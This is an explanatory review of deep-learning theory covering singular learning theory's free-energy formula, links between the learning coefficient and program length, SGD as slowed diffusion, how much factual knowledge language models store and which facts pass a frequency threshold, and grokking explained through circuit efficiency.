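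The formula also applies to separate regions of a single network's weight space, which makes it a rule for model selection. Suppose one region has a simple solution with L = 0.10 and λ = 50, and another has a more accurate one with L = 0.05 and λ = 500.

| Examples n | F, simple solution | F, accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 5,105 |
| 104,000 | 10,978 | 10,976 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 56,908 |

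The solution with the lower F has the higher posterior probability. Their F values are equal when 0.05n = 450 log n, at about 104,000 examples. With fewer examples, the simple solution is more probable even though its loss is twice as high. The switch is abrupt, and by 105,000 examples the odds in favour of the accurate solution are about e^47 to 1. Some researchers therefore use the theory to explain sudden changes during training, such as the delayed switch from memorising examples to using a rule.

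The formula leaves out smaller terms and chance differences between samples, both of which would move the exact crossing point. Watanabe's theorem also assumes independent examples, a loss that is an analytic function of the weights (a strong form of smoothness), and a network that can represent the source of the data exactly. Comparing two imperfect solutions goes beyond the case that last assumption covers.

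### Does a small λ explain generalisation?

A preference for small λ would explain generalisation only if the solutions with small λ also predict well. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023), a co-author of Mingard's counts on MNIST, denies that the theory shows this. Skalse argues that a Bayesian learner's preferences come from its prior over the weights and from which function each setting of the weights computes. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they reveal nothing specific about neural networks. They guarantee good predictions on problems that are typical under the model's own prior, but someone still has to show that real problems are. Skalse adds that the theorems describe the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already explains generalisation, whereas the puzzle is why networks generalise from limited data.

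Skalse gives the example of a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials up to degree four. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, a product of five. According to Skalse, if the only training example is the point (1, 1), the model is biased toward x⁴ over simpler functions through that point, because the weights that produce x⁴ can vary in more ways without changing the function.

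The volume law doesn't support this. With one data point, every setting that fits has λ = 1/2. With enough data to determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 whichever function is correct. But a designer could easily build an example that works by making a weight w near 1 affect the function only through (w − 1)³. The loss there would be (w − 1)⁶ and λ only 1/6, and the designer could give that advantage to a complicated function.

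The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, was unsure which polynomial had the smaller λ but agreed that such a model could exist. Murfet thought the theory was close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all, but far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data, though it narrows that question to why their λ is small. Murfet also conceded that popular accounts had led people to think the theory settled more than it does. Skalse accepted that small λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks.

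So the two hardly disagree about the mathematics, and the main criticism stands. It is plausible that neural networks with small λ predict well on real data, but nobody has derived this from the theory. Skalse's own explanation is that random networks are biased toward simple functions and that SGD roughly samples from this biased distribution. That explanation also has a gap, since Peleg and Hein found that SGD does much better than random sampling on small training sets.

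### Small λ and short programs

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats λ and description length as two separate notions of simplicity. In the exchange with Skalse, Murfet explained that Kolmogorov complexity measures the bits needed to state a program from scratch, whereas λ measures the bits needed to refine a solution that is already almost right. By the volume law, halving the permitted loss shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ, so the refinement takes about λ bits.

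A longer program can have a lower λ if it corrects its own errors. Suppose a computer misreads one symbol of a program with a small probability p, and the loss is the square of the resulting error rate. If the program reads the symbol once, the loss is proportional to p², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If it reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, at least two readings must be wrong to cause an error, so the loss is proportional to p⁴ and the symbol adds only 1/4. The instructions for voting can therefore lower λ even though they make the program longer.

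The researcher Lucius Bushnaq has tried to connect the two notions anyway. Bushnaq's *Proof idea* sketches a six-step argument that Bayesian learning on a transformer is approximately Solomonoff induction restricted to programs of limited length, running time and memory.

| Claim | Status in the original sketch |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction's total error is limited by the length of the shortest correct program | A slight variation on a textbook result |
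| A version with a limit on program length is still close to optimal if the process is simple | Probably proved already |
| So is a version with limits on time and memory, if some program within them predicts well | Seems provable |
| The choice of universal computer matters little | Should follow from known results |
| A transformer or recurrent network can act as such a limited computer | Existing proofs have minor problems |
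| Bayesian learning on the network is therefore a limited form of Solomonoff induction | Follows if the other five hold |

Bushnaq imagines that some of the weights simulate a universal computer and the rest store a program for it. A shorter program leaves more weights free to take any value, so more settings of the weights implement it. Shorter programs are therefore more probable even if every setting of the weights is equally probable beforehand.

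Murfet objected to the last step. In Solomonoff induction, the program's length enters through the prior and adds a fixed amount to the total error. In a network with continuous weights, that fixed amount matters less and less as λ log n grows. After a long exchange, they came close to agreeing that λ is at most about the length of the shortest program that fits, apart from a constant factor and the overhead of simulating the computer. λ could be far smaller, because the network may have a simpler way to make the same predictions. In Bushnaq's construction, the factor multiplying the program's length also grows with the width of the network, so the bound is loose. Bushnaq had by then built a replacement for the existing proofs about transformers but still described most of the argument as proof sketches. Bushnaq's later post, *From SLT to AIT*, derives an upper bound on the prediction error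 of Bayesian learning on neural networks that also covers data unlike the training data.

Sterkenburg argues that every learning method has restrictive assumptions, and that the suggestion that a network's prior stands in for Solomonoff's universal prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". Bushnaq's inequality would partly answer this objection if its proof can be completed, because it would relate the prior of one architecture to program length. That prior still wouldn't be universal, because the limits on length, time and memory are themselves restrictive assumptions.

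Even a complete proof would not cover SGD. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an earlier discussion between Bushnaq and two colleagues, the main counterexample is parity, the task of determining whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd number of 1s. The rule takes few bits to state, and simple linear algebra can find the subset. Gradient descent struggles because a guess that gets all but one member of the subset right does no better than chance on random inputs, so the gradient gives no useful direction. One of the colleagues, Dmitry, argued that SGD can only find solutions reachable from its starting point through a series of small improvements. Bushnaq agreed, and called SGD a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Bayesian learning.

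### Compressing language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that λ corresponds to a description length under one particular two-part code. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of probability distributions the network can represent, spaced so finely that neighbours are barely distinguishable with n examples. The length of each grid point's codeword is the negative logarithm of the share of weight space close to that point. At a spacing of about 1/n, that share is proportional to n^(−λ), so the codeword has length λ log n. Encoding the data with the chosen grid point then adds only a bounded amount to the length needed with the true distribution. The excess over the ideal code is therefore λ log n, as in Watanabe's formula.

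The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and that the source can be represented exactly. It is consistent with Murfet's distinction, because the code assigns short codewords to whatever fills a large part of the network's weight space, whether or not a short program could compute it.

Urdshals and colleagues then compressed Pythia, a family of open language models, at many stages of training and at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. One method stored each weight with fewer bits, and another replaced weight matrices with products of smaller matrices. They measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with a larger estimated λ tended to tolerate less compression. For the method that used fewer bits per weight, the relation was linear over much of training.

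Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so a second measurement that agrees with the estimates is valuable. But we should expect some agreement, because λ is estimated by disturbing the weights at random and recording the rise in loss, and rounding the weights also disturbs them.

### SGD as slowed diffusion

These results concern the posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) offers a theory of SGD on a loss with flat valleys. Mandt and colleagues had modelled SGD late in training as a particle jittering in a quadratic bowl. *Almost Bayesian* models it as a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the shape of the pores slows it down.

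In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of the time t, so a hundredfold increase in the number of steps takes the particle ten times as far. Trained networks usually move more slowly, with a distance proportional to t^α and α below 1/2. The theory gives the exponent as

α = d / (2λ)

where d, the spectral dimension, measures how fast the region that SGD has visited grows. While λ describes how much low-loss space there is near a solution, d describes how easily SGD gets around in it.

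Where λ is roughly constant, and if the process settles down at all, the long-run density of the weights is

density ∝ exp(−γL/D)

Here γ sets the strength of the downhill pull and D the speed of diffusion. Apart from the prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL), so SGD's distribution has the form of a tempered posterior with temperature nD/γ. D depends on λ and d, so the temperature can differ between regions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this to mean that SGD concentrates in some regions more than the posterior does because it can't reach the others in a reasonable time.

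The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, and diffusion that a single number can describe in each region. It also covers only plain SGD. With Adam and similar optimisers, d can change during training. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that a steady state may not exist, because label noise could keep the weights circulating, as happened in Chaudhari and Soatto's long runs.

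The experiments support slow diffusion better than they support the role of λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tracked the weights of small language models and image classifiers, and power laws fitted the movement almost perfectly. For one language model with 33 million weights, they estimated λ at 39 (a quadratic bowl would give 16.5 million) and α at 0.49, close to ordinary diffusion. For the image classifier ResNet-18, α was 0.004, so a hundredfold increase in steps adds only about 2 per cent to the distance. This result would fit almost any theory in which training has nearly stopped.

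They also tested the prediction that d is never larger than λ, and it held for all the language and image models they list. But they calculated d by fitting an exponent α to the weights' movement and multiplying it by 2λ, so the prediction holds whenever α is at most 1/2, whatever λ is. Better evidence for λ comes from networks trained on MNIST, where the average λ correlated strongly with the total distance the weights moved, at least with large batches and low learning rates.

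To test the link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior, researchers trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD ended in each cluster with samples from the Langevin method, which approximates the posterior. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the Langevin samples did. After the researchers corrected for the predicted temperature, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

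This is encouraging, but the correction contains an adjustable length scale ξ, through D = ξ^(2−2λ/d). The paper sets ξ to 0.5 after checking which values made the theoretical distribution fit the observed one. This choice matters a great deal because a smaller λ means faster diffusion when ξ is above 1 and slower diffusion when ξ is below 1. A convincing test would fix ξ on one task and use it to predict the frequencies on another.

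### Motion near singular minima

Three works from the second half of 2026 look more closely at how noise moves weights within flat valleys. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studied weights that start at zero loss and receive random kicks of equal strength in every direction.

For the loss a²b², the strip of weights near the line b = 0 with a loss below some small level has a width proportional to 1/|a|, so the valley widens towards the crossing. Random motion is more likely to lead into a wide part of the valley than a narrow one. This pulls the weights towards the crossing on average, with strength 1/|a|, which is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 100 at a distance of 0.01. Once the weights arrive, they stay there. In general, Larsson's analysis suggests that the weights drift towards regions of smaller λ, or of larger m where λ is equal, without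 having to climb a barrier.

That may explain why a sampler would find singular solutions, but Larsson didn't prove that the actual motion converges to this limiting behaviour, or that the motions in different regions join into a single process. The analysis also excludes ReLU networks, because their loss isn't analytic. Ordinary SGD differs in a more basic way, because once a network fits every example exactly, every batch has zero gradient and the kicks stop.

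When a barrier of height h separates two solutions with equal loss, the time needed to cross it becomes important. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, proved that at a low temperature T the average time to escape from one to the other is approximately

C × T^(λ−k/2) × (log 1/T)^(m−1) × exp(h/T)

where k is the number of weights, C is a constant, and λ and m describe the starting solution. At T = 0.01, lowering λ by 1 multiplies the time by about 100, if C stays the same. So solutions with small λ hold on to the weights longer as well as having more posterior probability. The theorem again requires equal noise in every direction, as well as weights that live on a closed, periodic space and a single ordinary pass between the two solutions. It also doesn't predict which solution training reaches first.

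Levine's "opposing staircases" problem is to determine whether λ, or something like it, rises by a step each time the loss falls by a step. In a deep linear network, the loss falls in steps because gradient descent learns strong components before weak ones, with a long plateau before each new component. In the free energy formula, the posterior also moves from simple solutions to more accurate and complex ones, but as the number of examples grows, rather than as training continues.

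The first obstacle is defining the exponent on a plateau. There the weights sit near a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions, so the volume of nearby settings that fit at least as well doesn't shrink to zero. Levine suggests measuring the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. This fails even in the smallest case, with one component and two weights, because the exponent falls from 1 at the saddle to 1/2 at the finished solution when it should rise. Larger networks or a better definition may still produce the second staircase, but until someone finds it, the resemblance between the two orders of learning is only an analogy.

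### When symmetry favours simple functions too strongly

*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to the weights that leave a network's function the same, such as doubling u and halving v in a network that computes uvx. These changes can continue without limit, so the weight settings that give a single function may have infinite volume. The paper adds a small penalty on large weights, calculates how the volume for each function grows as the penalty shrinks, and divides out the part of the growth that all functions share. The logarithm of what remains is an entropy that favours some functions over others under Langevin noise at a fixed temperature.

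The entropy creates no preference for the product uv, but for a product of two matrices it favours low rank, which means fewer independent components. Before the loss is taken into account, their formula gives a 2 × 2 product with components of strength 1 and 0.1 about 2.4 times the weight of one with two components of strength 1. In their 2,048 simulated runs with a 4 × 4 product and no penalty on the weights, the distribution of the two weakest components approached the prediction that included the entropy, not the one without it. Their proof that removing the penalty before training gives the same long-run result covers only simpler networks, which multiply each input by its own chain of weights.

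In ReLU networks the same effect favours inactive units. As the penalty shrinks, the volume of parameter settings with inactive units can grow so much faster than the rest that nearly all the probability ends up on networks whose output is close to zero. Portilheiro and colleagues call this "heat death". The prediction is for noisy training that runs forever with a vanishing penalty, so it need not happen in practice. A network that outputs zero for every input has learned nothing from its data, even though it is about as simple as a network can be.

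## 2020 to 2026: Which isolated facts a network stores

A preference for simple functions doesn't help a network learn an isolated fact such as a stranger's birthday, which it can only store or do without. But storing a fact takes space, so description length still predicts that a network will store only the isolated facts that come up often enough to justify the space. Several experiments have measured how much networks can store and which facts they do store.

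### The storage rule

Suppose a fact is worth b bits, meaning that it takes b bits to state it to someone who doesn't know it, and that it appears m times in the training text. In a two-part code, a sender who leaves the fact out of the model has to spell it out at every mention, which takes m × b bits in total. A sender who puts it in the model pays a storage cost of s bits once, and the mentions are then free. Storing the fact shortens the total if

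m × b > s

The number of bits s needed to store a fact depends on how efficiently the network uses its weights. At 2 bits of knowledge per weight, the figure from the experiments below, a 10-bit fact takes up five weights. If each weight takes 8 bits to store, s is 40 bits, and the fact is worth storing when it appears at least five times.

A real network has a fixed number of weights, which may be too few for all the facts that pass this test. It does best to store the facts that save the most bits for the space they take. Storing a fact saves m × b bits. If the space it needs is proportional to b, b cancels, and the saving per unit of space depends only on m. For example, storing a 30-bit passport number with 20 mentions saves 600 bits, but three 10-bit facts with 25 mentions each would fit in the same space and save 750. The network should therefore store the most frequent facts first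 until it is full, and the frequency of the last fact that fits is the threshold for being stored.

Take a million facts of 10 bits each and a network with a million weights that hold 2 bits each. The network has room for 200,000 facts, a fifth of the total. But some facts come up far more often than others. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation for language, the number of mentions of the k-th most frequent fact is proportional to 1/k. The 200,000 most frequent facts then account for this share of all mentions:

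(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200,000) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 12.78 / 14.39 ≈ 89 per cent

A network twice the size would store twice as many facts but cover only about 94 per cent of mentions.

If the text contains 100 million mentions, the threshold is about 35 mentions. Even the rarest fact has about seven, so every fact is worth storing by the first rule, and the network leaves out 800,000 of them only because it lacks room. In a text ten times as long with the same proportions, the threshold rises to about 350 mentions and the network stores the same 200,000 facts. So a fact's share of the text determines whether the network stores it, rather than its absolute number of mentions.

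The threshold comes from limited space, not from Bayes' rule, since an exact Bayesian with unlimited memory needs only one reliable mention of a fact to learn it.

### Why rare examples are worth memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked whether a learner with unlimited space should memorise an example that appears only once. In Feldman's model, the data come from many small groups, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle, and a learner often can't label a group correctly until it has seen an example from that group. Some of the n training examples will be the only ones from their groups. The learner can't tell from such an example whether its group makes up about 1/n of all data, and so has a fair chance of coming up again, or is so rare that memorising the example brings almost no benefit.

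Feldman proved that each such example the learner fails to fit adds a fixed amount to its expected error, equal to the average true frequency of a group that has appeared once. For 50,000 groups that follow Zipf's law and n = 50,000 training examples, this is about 0.47/n. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their group, so a learner that got all of them wrong would lose 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the loss to about 7 points, a large loss when the best possible learner has an error of about 15 per cent.

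Feldman also gave a testable definition of memorisation, as the probability that the trained model labels an example correctly minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. One could identify axioms in a language model the same way, by leaving a fact out of training and checking whether the network can still produce it.

Some of the evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. Feldman cites an experiment where such a method reached 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 per cent for ordinary training. Feldman and Zhang later identified memorised examples in standard image collections and found that removing them from training lowered accuracy significantly. They also found many test images that a network labelled correctly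 only if a similar-looking image had been in the training set. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare items.

Feldman's argument assumes no limit on how much a network can store. If capacity is limited, a network should drop rare examples first, which fits reports that compressing a model reduces accuracy most on less common groups.

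### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a network can store by training language models on invented biographies. They drew the facts at random so that hardly any helped to predict another. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date takes 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 48. In a set of a million people, each name adds about 7 bits, so the set contains about 55 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used a trained model's performance to calculate the minimum number of bits it had to contain.

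The result was close to 2 bits per parameter (weight) across a wide range of model sizes and shapes when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it fell to 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the million biographies takes a network with roughly 27 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

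Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model that can do arithmetic may complete a sum correctly without having stored it, so to exclude such generalisation they trained networks on random sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so if a trained network can encode it in fewer bits, the difference must be stored in the weights. As the dataset grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the network's capacity. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

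In real text, some of what a network learns is also useful for other text. Morris and colleagues separated this part from memorisation using a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the network needs 70, they count the 30-bit difference as memorised. They count whatever the reference model can also predict as generalisation.

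The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the biographical facts, which the network met in many different wordings. They didn't count the capacity it used for the sentences themselves. Morris and colleagues counted everything that shortened the encoding of fixed sequences. They also trained for much longer. Their network with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 36,000 sequences, and with a dataset of that size it would have seen each one more than 50,000 times. This may explain part of the gap, although Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their figure. (Morris and colleagues put the figure of 2 down to an estimate "via quantization", but Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights only in a separate test.)

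Two bits is the more useful figure for predicting which facts a language model stores, because facts appear in many wordings in real texts. It is probably too high for rare facts.

### Frequency thresholds in trained networks

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, derived a threshold from a two-part code in which the model can have at most C bits. If fact i makes up a share p_i of the data and the model spends r_i bits on it, the problem is to

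minimise Σ p_i D_i(r_i), subject to Σ r_i ≤ C

where D_i is the loss that remains on that fact. To solve it, they assumed that each extra bit reduces the remaining loss by a constant factor. The best allocation then spends nothing on facts below a certain frequency. Above it, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the frequency. If each bit halves the loss, a fact eight times as frequent as the threshold gets three bits. This makes the threshold softer than in the all-or-nothing rule above, since facts just above it are stored only in part.

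To test this, Pan and colleagues trained networks with 3.4 million to 253 million parameters on biographies of 400,000 invented people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. Small networks learned only the most frequent facts, while larger ones also learned rarer facts. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times. They report that this held however many passes the network made through the data, though the training setup they describe has only four passes. Networks trained on web pages showed a similar cutoff on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects.

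In real training data, facts also compete for space with grammar, style and everything else worth learning. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked out the consequences. A bit of capacity spent on a fact saves f bits per token of text, where f is the fact's share of the text. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A × M^(−α), apart from a constant. Then the last bit spent on web text saves αA × M^(−α−1), and a fact is worth storing only if f is larger than that. The threshold is therefore

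f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on a mixture of web text and biographies and measured an exponent of 1.152 for the biographies. To test the theory, they estimated α from the loss on web text. Their estimate of 0.283 predicts an exponent of 1.283. With exponents between these two values, a network ten times as large should store facts 14 to 19 times as rare. This is the most convincing support for the capacity account, because the prediction uses only the loss on web text, not how well the networks recalled the biographies.

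The threshold can be abrupt. Gu and colleagues trained a network with 410 million parameters on web text mixed with 1.28 million biographies. It recalled almost none of the facts in the biographies when they made up 30 per cent of the data, but about 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for the same pattern in published language models. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the references existed. One of the researchers co-founded the service, which agreed with human raters in 94 per cent of cases. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, a formula with two inputs, model size and the number of papers on the topic, explained 60 per cent of the variation in the quality of the references. Larger models also recalled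 less-cited papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for one with 405 billion.

In their formula, a tenfold increase in model size makes up for about 1,650 times fewer papers on a topic, far more than the factor of 14 to 19 from Gu and colleagues. One likely reason is that the number of papers on a topic is a poor measure of how often a particular fact appears, since new papers mostly add new facts. The comparison is also only observational, and Smith and colleagues say showing causation would require controlled training experiments.

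### Which facts, or only how many

For isolated facts, the coding account predicts the same learning order as the simpler theory that networks store whatever they see most often, because b cancels. Evidence that networks learn frequent facts first therefore can't favour either account. The coding account also predicts how many facts fit and how the threshold changes with the size of the network and the value of the competing text.

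The rule doesn't determine which facts a network will store when all of them are equally frequent. Gu and colleagues proved that the loss then depends only on the total number of bits stored. Pan and colleagues found, however, that small networks learned people's majors, which have few possible values, before facts with more possible values. If each fact had a fixed overhead, such as the capacity needed to link it to a name, the rule would favour the opposite order, because a longer fact spreads the overhead over more bits. Their scoring method may partly explain the order they observed, since a network that has stored only a few bits about each fact will get the short ones right first.

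The same theorem implies that the loss on equally frequent facts should fall steadily as networks get larger. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the loss stayed nearly flat up to a critical size and then dropped sharply. The smaller networks may still have been using their capacity for sentence patterns, which appear in every biography, and this would reconcile the result with the theory.

A result from Allen-Zhu and Li is harder to explain. They mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk data. With 100 appearances per fact, the network stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When they put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, it stored half as much, even though the marker doesn't change the frequency of the facts, their length or the number of parameters. Naming the source of encyclopedia passages might have the same effect in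 real text. So the account predicts roughly how many facts a well-trained network stores, and that they will tend to be the frequent ones, but it can't reliably predict whether the network will store a particular fact.

### Capacity or number of updates

Frequent facts also get more gradient updates, which could explain the thresholds even if the network had room for every fact. If a network needs 500 updates before it can recall a fact, for example, it won't learn facts with fewer mentions.

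Several results fit this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity figure doubled between 100 and 1,000 appearances per fact. In their junk experiment, the reduction by a factor of 20 at 100 appearances shrank to a factor of 3 at 300, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000, so most of it came from too little training. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) tested the effect of noise in the gradients. At the same point in training, the noise did not impair learning of facts with 64 exposures, but facts with two exposures needed about 1.3 times as many exposures to be learned equally well. Rare facts are also less well learned at any given step, so the experiment doesn't show whether rarity or weak recall makes them vulnerable.

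But the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues trained a network with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies, which made up 20 per cent of the data. Recall stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, although 1,000 appearances had been enough for Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained on biographies alone. The network also had enough total space. If each of the 320,000 biographies contained about 47 bits, they came to 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the network could hold 140 million. On the capacity account, the network didn't store the biographies because using the space for web text reduced its loss more.

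More passes can even reduce recall. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same documents for 100 passes, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while its loss on the text kept falling.

Network size also affects what a network learns. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that when tasks were inserted into a language model's training data at controlled frequencies, wide networks learned rare tasks that narrow ones did not. A capacity limit would produce this result, but wide networks may also learn more from each update. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified language model, limited capacity can make loss depend on model size even without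 any effect from the training process.

In a stronger version of the updates explanation, training on other text gradually overwrites what the network has stored. Suppose each mention of a fact adds g to the strength of its trace in the weights, and each step on other text removes a fraction d of that strength. With f mentions per step, the strength settles at about fg/d. If recall requires a minimum strength, facts mentioned below some frequency won't be recalled however long training continues. The 3,000 appearances in Gu and colleagues' experiment are therefore evidence against a simple count of updates, but not against overwriting. Gu and colleagues also found that the number of steps needed to learn the biographies grew at least exponentially as the biographies' share of the data fell. That looks more like very slow learning than a fixed limit on what the network can hold.

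An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by inserting the same target facts at the same training steps in every run and changing only the rest of the data. Every run would then have the same number and spacing of updates on the target facts. The table gives each explanation's predicted recall of those facts for a network with room for them but not for many others.

| Rest of the training data | Only the number of updates matters | Capacity is the limit | Other text overwrites facts |
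|---|---|---|---|
| Text the network already predicts well | High | High | High |
| Random strings, each appearing once | High | High | Low |
| New facts, each repeated more often than the target facts | High | Low | Low |

Random strings are the most informative filler, because they cause large changes to the weights but contain nothing worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk data are the closest to random strings. The junk did great damage when each fact appeared 100 times and little when each appeared 1,000 times, which suggests that overwriting is real but that enough repetition can overcome it. Gu and colleagues used web text, which contains far more worth learning than a small network can hold, and even 3,000 appearances weren't enough. This contrast favours capacity as the limit for facts with thousands of repetitions, but the two experiments also differed in their networks and mixture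 proportions. For facts with a hundred mentions or fewer, the number of updates probably matters at least as much as capacity.

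## 2021 to 2026: When a network replaces stored examples with a rule

A network can learn a person's birthday only by storing it, but when many examples follow a common rule, it can switch from storing the answers to computing them with the rule. Researchers have studied this switch mostly on small arithmetic tables, where they know the rule and can check every answer.

### The table and the rule

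Addition modulo 113 takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log2(113) ≈ 6.8 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits.

A person can state the rule in a sentence, but a network has to build it out of weights. Suppose this takes 20,000 bits, however many training examples there are. Storing N examples takes 6.8N bits, so the two are equal at about 2,900 examples, or 23 per cent of the table. Each further example multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 113.

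The break-even point also depends on how the network would store the examples. If it treats 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as one entry, the examples take less space to store, and the break-even point for a random sample of the table rises to about 3,400.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables like this one. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and approached perfect accuracy there only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

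With less data, the jump came much later. On a table of permutations, when the training set was 25 to 30 per cent of the table, training on 1 per cent less data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method.

Half the table for modulo 97 is about 4,700 examples, well past the break-even point calculated above, yet the network relied on stored answers for a very long time. Description length can therefore predict, at most, which solution training ends with, and the delay has other causes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, relate it to the overall size of the weights. A network can fit its training data with very large weights, but it generalises only when their size is in a middle range. Using this idea, they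 produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, so it isn't unique to neural networks.

### Circuit efficiency

Why does training move to the rule at all, once the network already gets every training answer right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the fact that log loss can still fall at that point, because the network can become more confident. To do so, it has to give the right answers higher scores, which takes larger weights, and weight decay penalises those. The full loss is

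loss = log loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Suppose the network contains two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that each produce answers. One has memorised the examples and the other applies the rule. If the rule circuit produces a higher score from the same total weight, it is more efficient, and training can lower the loss by strengthening it and weakening the other. Grokking occurs when the more efficient circuit is also slower to develop.

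The rule circuit can stay the same as examples are added, but the memorising circuit has to accommodate each new one, so memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. At some critical dataset size the two circuits are equally efficient. This is the same argument as the calculation in bits, with squared weights in place of bits. It is also Bayesian in form, because a penalty on squared weights is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior, up to a constant. However, the comparison uses only the best setting of the weights for each circuit and leaves out the volume around it.

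Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how a small transformer does this task after grokking. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer, using several frequencies at once. Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, so that they could only memorise, and others on large parts of the addition table, where they checked that almost all of the output came from the angle method. As the theory predicted, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score as the dataset grew, but the networks using the rule did not.

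The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they were perfect, then continued with only a small part of it. Nothing in the smaller dataset contradicts the rule, but below the critical size memorising is more efficient again. Accuracy on the removed entries fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining ones stayed perfect. The drop was sharp and, as the theory predicted, came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking" and found it on many other tables.

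Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. At least six of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples ended with middling accuracy on new sums. Varma and colleagues chose this range to be somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. If the critical size were below 1,500, the rule would take fewer than about 10,000 bits, half the figure assumed above.

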